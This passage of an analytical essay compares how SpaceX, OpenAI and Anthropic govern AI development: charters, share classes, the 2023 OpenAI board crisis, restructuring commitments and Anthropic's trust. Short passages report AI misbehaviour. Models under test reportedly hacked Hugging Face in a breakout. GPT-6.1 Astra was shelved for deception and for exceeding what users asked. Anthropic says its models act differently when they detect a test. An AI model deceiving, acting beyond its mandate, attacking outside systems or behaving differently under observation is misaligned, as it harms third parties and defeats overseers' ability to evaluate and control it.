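SpaceX's stated mission is to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The prospectus presents a second home for humanity as insurance against existential threats. This is close to what Goshen and Hamdani meant by an idiosyncratic vision. The charter protects Musk's freedom to pursue it, so investors cannot make him stop if they decide that a city on Mars is a waste of money.

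The charter does not bind Musk to the mission, however. Its purpose clause allows "any lawful act or activity", the same wording as in the first Texas charter, SpaceX's *Certificate of Formation*. SpaceX could therefore abandon Mars without amending the clause, and a shareholder who sued could not claim that the company had breached it. Musk's pay gives him a reason to continue, because a billion shares of it depend on the colony. But he was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the incentive may be weaker than the number suggests.

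AI safety has even less protection. The prospectus describes no independent panel that can delay a model and no test that a model must pass before release. Musk's award from the xAI merger depends on market value and computing capacity in space, and he could earn all of it without meeting any safety target. He has warned about the dangers of AI for years and signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Investors cannot overrule him, whether he acts on those warnings or ignores them to beat rivals.

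At SpaceX, the answers to all four questions come back to Musk. He elects most of the directors. In practice, he also decides what the mission requires, because no outsider has a clear right to enforce it. He can approve any charter amendment that his board proposes, and others cannot change Class B's rights without his consent. He can also take some opportunities to his other companies, so he could move AI work out of SpaceX.

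Musk's departure would not necessarily end the arrangement. Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to relatives, family trusts or non-profits that the family controls. His heirs could inherit the power to choose the board of a leading AI developer without sharing his interest in Mars or his fears about AI.

The charter would allow a better succession. Class B shares can keep their votes when they pass to a trust whose purpose the shareholder defines, and professional trustees may run that trust. Musk could set up a trust much like the Chouinards' Patagonia Purpose Trust and leave control to trustees who had to put safety first. He already holds about 127 million Class B shares through the Mission Trust, but he is its trustee. The charter's share terms don't require him to name an independent successor or to give that trust the rest of his votes.

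## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and its 2025 restructuring

Musk sought control of OpenAI before he had lasting control of SpaceX. By 2017 he and the nonprofit laboratory's other founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had decided that they needed far more money to compete with Google, and they began to discuss a for-profit company. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Sutskever's later testimony that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Altman testified that when the others asked what would happen to this control when Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk says he proposed a majority stake that would shrink as others invested.

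The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in 2018. Those who stayed chose a structure in which no founder or investor would have voting control.

### A company without a controlling shareholder

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

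A nonprofit has no owners, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. They also governed the company beneath the nonprofit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but could not vote on directors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported later testimony by Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the arrangement worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

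Altman was chief executive and a director, but had no voting control. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though Musk's lawyer later accused him of leaving out an indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora. Any four members could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

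### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, hindering its work, but gave no examples. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned that day, and three others followed, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

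Investors and executives spent Saturday pressing the board to bring Altman back. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was initially excited about the idea, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputes Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported the merger.

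Murati had moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023), and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Luciano-Adams reported that Nadella later testified he had offered to make room for any departing OpenAI employees to prevent the lab's collapse.

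On Monday employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message OpenAI published the following week,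 Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

### Why the directors acted

Most of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from testimony in Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

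Toner testified that no single reason led the board to dismiss Altman. CBS News quotes her describing "a pattern of behavior" that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described repeated crises and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the previous board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board that month.

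One weakness of the review is that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also published only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers judged Altman's conduct. But the finding that no dangerous product triggered the dismissal is more credible, because it fits the account of Toner, who had no reason to help Altman.

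Safety still mattered to the dispute. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo raised the same matter, but he had relied on Murati's account and later testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place. If the allegation was true, the directors could not rely on their chief executive's word about safety. McCauley testified that the directors worried about their oversight when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

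The directors were therefore fighting over the information they needed to oversee safety, not over whether to release a particular model. Nobody had asked founders or investors to accept an expensive delay, so the crisis provides little evidence about which group is more careful. It provides better evidence about whether directors with full legal authority can remove a chief executive they no longer trust.

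### A sound power, badly used

The directors may have lost because they handled the dismissal poorly. WilmerHale found that they had rushed it without warning important partners, completing a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, some of which he had not checked with the people involved.

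The directors had a reason for secrecy, since giving Altman a month to respond would also have given him a month to rally staff and investors before the vote. But without telling him, they could still have asked outside lawyers to check the memo, found a permanent successor and written an explanation detailed enough for employees to judge. Instead, they gave hundreds of people one vague sentence to explain why they had removed a popular leader.

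David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. His testimony supports the directors' use of their power, but Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he answered assuming that its version of the facts was true.

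The criticism of the process is well supported, whether or not the directors were right about Altman. Better preparation would probably have won over some employees, but it would not have removed their interest in the share sale or Microsoft's interest in protecting its $13 billion investment.

### What staff and capital could do without votes

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, put more weight on those interests. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), published within weeks of the crisis, he argued that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive.

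*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from a term used by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Amoral drift is the tendency of market pressure to pull a company towards profit even when the people behind it have other values. Founders can remove one source of that pressure by denying investors a vote, but the note argues that an AI company still faces pressure from others it depends on, including skilled employees and large technology partners.

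Suppose an employee expected to sell $1 million of stock in the share sale, which had a 90 percent chance of going ahead if Altman returned but only 20 percent if he did not. His return would be worth $700,000 to that employee on average. Many who signed the letter may also have sincerely believed that he was the best person to lead OpenAI, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how much of the support came from loyalty and how much from money.

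Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. People who quit in protest usually have to find new jobs one by one, and each may hesitate to go first. Nadella's offer let them leave together and continue similar work at a wealthy company. Microsoft could also supply the computing power, as it already did for OpenAI.

The directors could still have refused to give in, because their duty was to the mission rather than the company's survival. Toner seems to have taken this duty seriously. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and so defeat its mission, she replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since a safety mission might sometimes require a laboratory to close.

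In November 2023, however, refusing to reinstate Altman would probably not have stopped the research, because the directors could not control where OpenAI's staff worked next. Most of the researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation whose shareholders elect the board. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to keep them under a nonprofit, even with Altman in charge.

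Altman returned without supervoting shares. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played at the trial, Altman acknowledged that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. A ban on dual-class stock would have made no difference, because his power came from people who wanted him to stay.

That power was also less secure than Musk's at SpaceX. The board could have dismissed Altman the same day if employees and investors had lost confidence in him, whereas SpaceX's charter protects Musk even if everyone else at the company wants him to leave. Altman's dependence on their support is only a partial advantage for a safety mission, because employees and investors who own stock may turn against a chief executive for being too cautious.

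### Whether the mission lock failed

OpenAI's legal structure survived the crisis. The nonprofit kept its mission and its control of the company, and investors gained no votes. The departing directors also won some concessions. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, D'Angelo remained, and Altman had to accept an outside review.

But the old board could not sustain its most important decision, the firing of Altman, and it negotiated its own replacement with him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included the removal of the old directors and Nadella's approval of the new ones. Altman replied that the outgoing board had formally rehired him and appointed its successors. His answer is legally correct, but it leaves out that the directors acted under threat of mass resignation.

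The owner of Ben & Jerry's displaced the people responsible for protecting its mission by changing the rules on who could serve, but no rule change was needed at OpenAI. OpenAI's mission lock protected the nonprofit's stated purpose and legal control, but did not enable the nonprofit's directors to replace the chief executive.

Later events give some reason to think that this weakened the mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, including hers. But Campbell testified for Musk, and she also said that OpenAI had been growing more commercial throughout her years there, so it is hard to tell how much the change of board contributed.

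### Investors' money and the restructuring

Within a year of the crisis, investors made their funding depend on OpenAI changing its structure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

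OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit mainly funding charitable work. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the company became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27 percent.

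The restructuring gave investors shares without profit caps. The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, but the nonprofit would then have received everything above them to spend on its mission of benefiting humanity. It now receives a proportion of the gains instead, which can shrink when OpenAI issues new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22.3 percent, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring.

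Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value, in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the restructuring, without properly evaluating what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the foundation's stake was worth around $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the foundation could have had more.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, regardless of how much of the company it owns. A nonprofit body with a minority of the capital therefore decides who runs the business, as at Novo Nordisk.

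### What charity law let the states demand

Founders and investors who control an ordinary corporation can agree to drop its stated purpose, but a charity's directors cannot, because the law commits the charity's assets to its purpose. A charity has no shareholders to complain if directors misuse those assets, so the state attorney general enforces the commitment for the public.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over the nonprofit because it was incorporated there. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over its charitable assets in his state, and reincorporating in a more lenient state would not have removed them from California's oversight. OpenAI's founders accepted this public supervision when they formed it as a nonprofit in 2015, and neither they nor later investors could remove it by rewriting a charter.

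Both attorneys general could have gone to court to try to stop the restructuring. In return for not objecting, they obtained 20 commitments, which Not For Private Gain has reviewed one by one. The table lists the commitments most important for safety.

| Commitment | What was publicly known by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | In force, though a stock-market listing could raise new questions |
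| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | In the charter, but OpenAI has not published how it defines these matters |
| The foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
| The foundation must approve a change of mission or a sale of major assets | No sign of a breach |
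| The company supplies the staff and resources the foundation needs | The agreement is secret, and no staff are known to work on oversight |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the foundation's board | Met by an appointment in September 2026 |

The rule on safety decisions goes well beyond the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. If OpenAI's directors delay a dangerous model, investors cannot argue that the directors should have given more weight to lost revenue. However, it is hard to decide which matters count as safety. Halting a release plainly does, but the directors might see it as an ordinary business decision whether to spend $5 billion of computing power on a new product or on safety research.

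The attorneys general turned a power the safety committee already had into a commitment to two states. The committee had reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, according to OpenAI, and by February 2025 it could delay a release until concerns were resolved, as OpenAI (2025) reported in an update on its voluntary commitments. Without the commitment to the states, the power was voluntary and OpenAI could have withdrawn it at any time. The committee can now stop a model even if it passes the company's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

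### Why Musk's lawsuit left the main question open

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and he claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. At trial he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to weaken a competitor of xAI.

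On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

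OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that the change was proper. The case also shows why it matters that a public official can enforce a charity's purpose. Musk had a rival company to promote and waited too long, and the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit were even less likely to be able to sue. The lawsuit did bring out much of the evidence about 2023, including documents and testimony that the WilmerHale summary had left out.

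### How independent the foundation is

The foundation can remove the company's directors, but most of the people who would vote on a removal are those same directors. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Later that month, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He can observe the company's board meetings but not vote in them.

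Christiano's appointment came a few weeks before the attorneys general's deadline and brought expertise to the safety committee. After the appointment, nine of eleven directors sat on both boards. If Kolter and Christiano thought the company's directors had neglected safety, they would have to persuade at least four of those directors to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues.

Business ties add to the problem. Not For Private Gain counted six of the original ten directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of Quora, the bank BNY and the digital bank Nubank, which are all OpenAI customers. Altman was the only director from management, so the board could meet a narrow definition of independence. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that for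 directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

One advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who also govern the company can question its executives and see its accounts directly. The outside directors in 2023 relied on Altman for information and came to distrust what he told them. As observers, however, Kolter and Christiano can get much of the same information without owing duties to the company's shareholders, so a foundation board made up mostly of such observers would be both informed and more independent.

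The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said it had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. He did not publicly identify the models, and some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. Even so, the committee succeeded where the old board had failed, perhaps because staff and investors can accept a delay much more easily than the removal of their chief executive.

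Power over releases does little about dangers that arise before a release. The lawsuit by four nonprofits describes a July 2026 breakout in which models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

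The committee's remit covers model development as well as releases, so it could have intervened. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told it about the warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them. When Musk's lawyers asked Taylor about safety staff at the nonprofit, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". The coalition saw this as a sign that OpenAI does not take the foundation's oversight seriously. Taylor may only have meant that the company employs the safety researchers. But a committee that depends on them for all its information has the same weakness as the board McCauley described.

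The settlement would also do little to prevent a repeat of 2023. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights, but apparently not before it replaces its own directors. If the foundation's board dismissed Altman again and the staff threatened to leave, the directors could still resign within days and hand over to successors whom he and the investors preferred.

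The attorneys general secured more protection for the mission than OpenAI had first offered. They ensured that a charity would still choose the company's directors, and they made the safety committee's authority harder to withdraw. They did not secure a foundation board whose members were mostly not on the company's board, or a staff to keep the foundation's board informed. The commitments also require OpenAI's leaders to meet regularly with the attorneys general, so the officials' continued attention may matter as much as the written terms.

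### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made an expensive safety decision on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models.

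It is not publicly known who made the decision. Jain explained it, but she is not reported to have made it. Under the company's safety policy, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee could also have ordered a halt. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part, a description that does not identify who within the organisation made it.

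If Altman shelved the model on his own authority, the decision is evidence that a chief executive without voting control can put safety ahead of revenue, whereas if the committee overruled him, it is evidence that the mission lock works. Engineers may also have persuaded everyone involved, so that nobody had to use a formal power. OpenAI had further reasons for caution after the Hugging Face attack, including the risk of lawsuits and closer attention from the attorneys general.

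Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, because its rivals may not show the same restraint. He wants governments to assess new models before release. OpenAI could at least say whether its safety committee asked for the delay. Not For Private Gain has urged it to disclose such interventions in the annual mission report that the attorneys general require.

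## Anthropic's trust and its founders' controlling share

Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Shortly before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, its seven co-founders also obtained a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote, so the company now combines a mission lock with founder control.

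### How the trust came to choose most of the board

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* contrasts it with the usual arrangement, in which directors answer to stockholders and often receive stock as pay. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

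Outsiders found it hard to tell whether this was happening. The news site Vox had reported that the trust would elect its first director in autumn 2023. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that Anthropic had not said whether the trust had done so, or who was on the board. The trust's first announced choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024.

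The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It filled the last of the four seats in April with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Kreps resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). This left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's appointees held a majority for only a few weeks between January and early October.

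Four of the trust's five positions are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs, a physicist, joined in October. Trustees choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

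The founders' share came much later than the trust. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its leaders extra votes, which they had never had, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. By September it was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its shares began trading on November 19. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

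### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes, two of which consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other stockholders | General matters, including three directors, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
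| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, including three directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four directors | No |

Of the two controlling shares, Class T has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg explains that Class F lapses once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Heirs do not count towards the three, whereas at SpaceX Musk's family could inherit his ten-vote shares. When Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Outside shareholders will then be able to win the three general seats gradually, but the trust will still choose the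 majority of the board.

Class A shares do not convert into any other class. Class N shares generally become Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could sell buyers votes that it cannot use itself. The buyers would still share the same 49.9 percent with the other Class A holders.

The "limited matters" in Class E include certain directors whom the trust chooses. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees cannot be sure of filling all four on their own. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, but they also have a small formal role.

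### Half the votes with a fiftieth of the company

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own about 1.68 billion. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, which Lichtenberg describes as about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for charitable and mission-related purposes. That implies about 16.9 billion shares in total, of which the founders own 9.9 percent.

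The first day's closing price implies a slightly different total number of shares. The stock closed 17 percent above the offer price, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. At about $97 a share, that value implies 18 billion shares, which would put the founders' stake at 9.3 percent. New shares probably explain most of the difference. Anthropic issued about 1.1 billion in the public offering, and another 313 million to the business partners who bought $26 billion of Class N stock, if they also paid the offer price of $83.

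Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. After those gifts, the co-founders would together own 336 million shares, about 2 percent of the company on either count, and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. Founders with 2 percent in ordinary high-vote stock would need about 50 votes per share to have the same control.

The gap could grow much wider. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and still keep a say over Class F. If all seven did that, they would together own about 0.2 percent of the company. If only three of them stayed, those three would own less than 0.1 percent.

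The founders would then be small-minority controllers of the kind Bebchuk and Kastiel warned about, though by giving shares away instead of selling them. Each would still have stock worth about $4 billion at the offer price, so they would gain a great deal if the share price rose.

### If the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, and the founders want to release it anyway. The trustees could not directly order a halt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. A few days before Anthropic filed the prospectus, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the trust as able to block important decisions. To block a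 product release, the trust would apparently have to act through the directors it elects.

Those directors could outvote the other three and delay the model. A board can also dismiss a chief executive who disobeys it. If the trust's own directors sided with the founders, the trustees could remove them and elect others. On paper, the trustees can overrule the founders as long as they stay united and their four directors are in place.

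In practice the trustees might run out of time. Management can release a model in a day, but the trustees would first have to learn of the danger, persuade their directors and perhaps find new ones. The earlier charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but selling access to a model through a website may not count as a transfer.

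One empty seat among the trust directors could also change the result, because the old tie-breaking rule would have let Dario Amodei decide if they split three to three with the other directors. If the charter adopted for the listing keeps that rule, the trustees need all four seats filled before a dispute begins.

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Directors have general authority over the company, so they could insist on making that decision. But a chief executive who never brought it to the board might not be breaking any specific rule. At OpenAI, by contrast, the foundation's safety committee has an express power to halt a release.

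The trustees would also depend on what the company knows about its own models. As Gadinis (2026) points out, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. The company adds that it may lose sight of some of its processes because Claude writes most of its code. Management could therefore leave the trustees badly informed without hiding anything.

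### If the founders want to weaken the trust

The founders can win any general shareholder vote, but a charter amendment first needs the board's support, and the trust elects most of the board. An amendment removing the special rights of Class T stock, which the trust holds, would also normally need the trust's consent. The founders therefore could not remove those rights by amendment unless the trustees agreed.

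*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* similarly concluded that, under an earlier charter, the Class T share lasts until the trust chooses to convert it and the company cannot disempower its holder before then. In October 2026, loops found that conversion required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Nothing in that charter let other shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to come from the trust's own agreement.

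Anthropic has said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman objected that nobody could judge this "failsafe" without knowing the thresholds, and that Amazon and Google might own enough stock to use it. Removing the trust reportedly requires an 85 percent vote, but how hard that is to reach depends on whose votes count.

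If removing the trust takes 85 percent of the general vote, the founders' Class F share supplies 50.1 points and they need another 34.9, or about 70 percent of all Class A votes. Amazon, Google and the charitable fund have about a third of the company in non-voting shares, which leaves at most 12 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 14 percent of those and would need the votes of roughly two-thirds of the rest. Many small shareholders never vote, so this would be difficult without a strong reason to remove the trust, such as a takeover offer that the trust's directors had refused.

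If every share with a claim on profits counts equally, the founders lose most of their influence over a vote to remove the trust. Zinner gives Amazon 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, so either could almost block the removal alone. Together they certainly could, although Stein-Perlman feared that these two companies might remove the trust.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees may be more willing to do so than outside shareholders, because they work for the founders and many own stock. OpenAI's employees supported Altman against the board in 2023, which suggests that employees may not be neutral judges between management and its overseers. But many of Anthropic's employees may have joined because of the safety mission, and they could refuse to side with the founders.

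The founders could also weaken the trust more quietly by influencing who serves on it. The existing trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. That committee does not have to be independent, because the trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on it. The notice gives the founders a chance to object to an appointment, though not to veto it. Trustees also serve one-year terms, which adds to the pressure because a trustee who causes trouble needs the others' support again within months.

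Magnum displaced Ben & Jerry's directors by changing who was eligible to serve. Shareholders of a Delaware company can usually amend its bylaws, so Anthropic's founders might use their majority to try something similar. The trust is in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board because it owns a share with voting rights and does not depend on a merger agreement alone. A court would probably scrutinize a bylaw meant to defeat those rights.

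### If investors want less spent on safety

Public shareholders cannot win this dispute by voting. Even if every Class A shareholder outside the founding group voted to cut safety research, the Class F share would defeat the proposal. Those shareholders also could not elect any of the seven directors. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the company but have no general vote.

Investors could sue over the balancing duty, which Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, as Gadinis reports. But a challenge to informed spending on safety would be hard to win. A suit would mainly let shareholders embarrass the company and make it explain its budget.

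Some investors have more influence through their financing contracts than through their shares. Contracts with Google, Broadcom and other suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that holding these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Google also sells competing AI models, so it might even welcome a delay to an Anthropic product.

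Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. It had to pay $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments in the year after September 30, so even without counting its revenue, it could probably disappoint investors for a while. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing. If a safety policy greatly reduced revenue for several years, Anthropic would eventually need more money from people who had no vote on the policy but could refuse to provide funding.

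### If the founders disagree

Four founders can cast the entire Class F vote, even if the other three object. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If the founders deadlocked over a merger and Class A split 60 to 40 in favour, Class F would split the same way, and the merger would get 60 percent of the total vote.

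A deadlock among the founders gives outside shareholders power that they otherwise lack, although the founders' own Class A shares still count. The founders will therefore usually have a strong reason to settle their differences in private. Public shareholders may see all seven founders vote together for years without learning that three of them were opposed.

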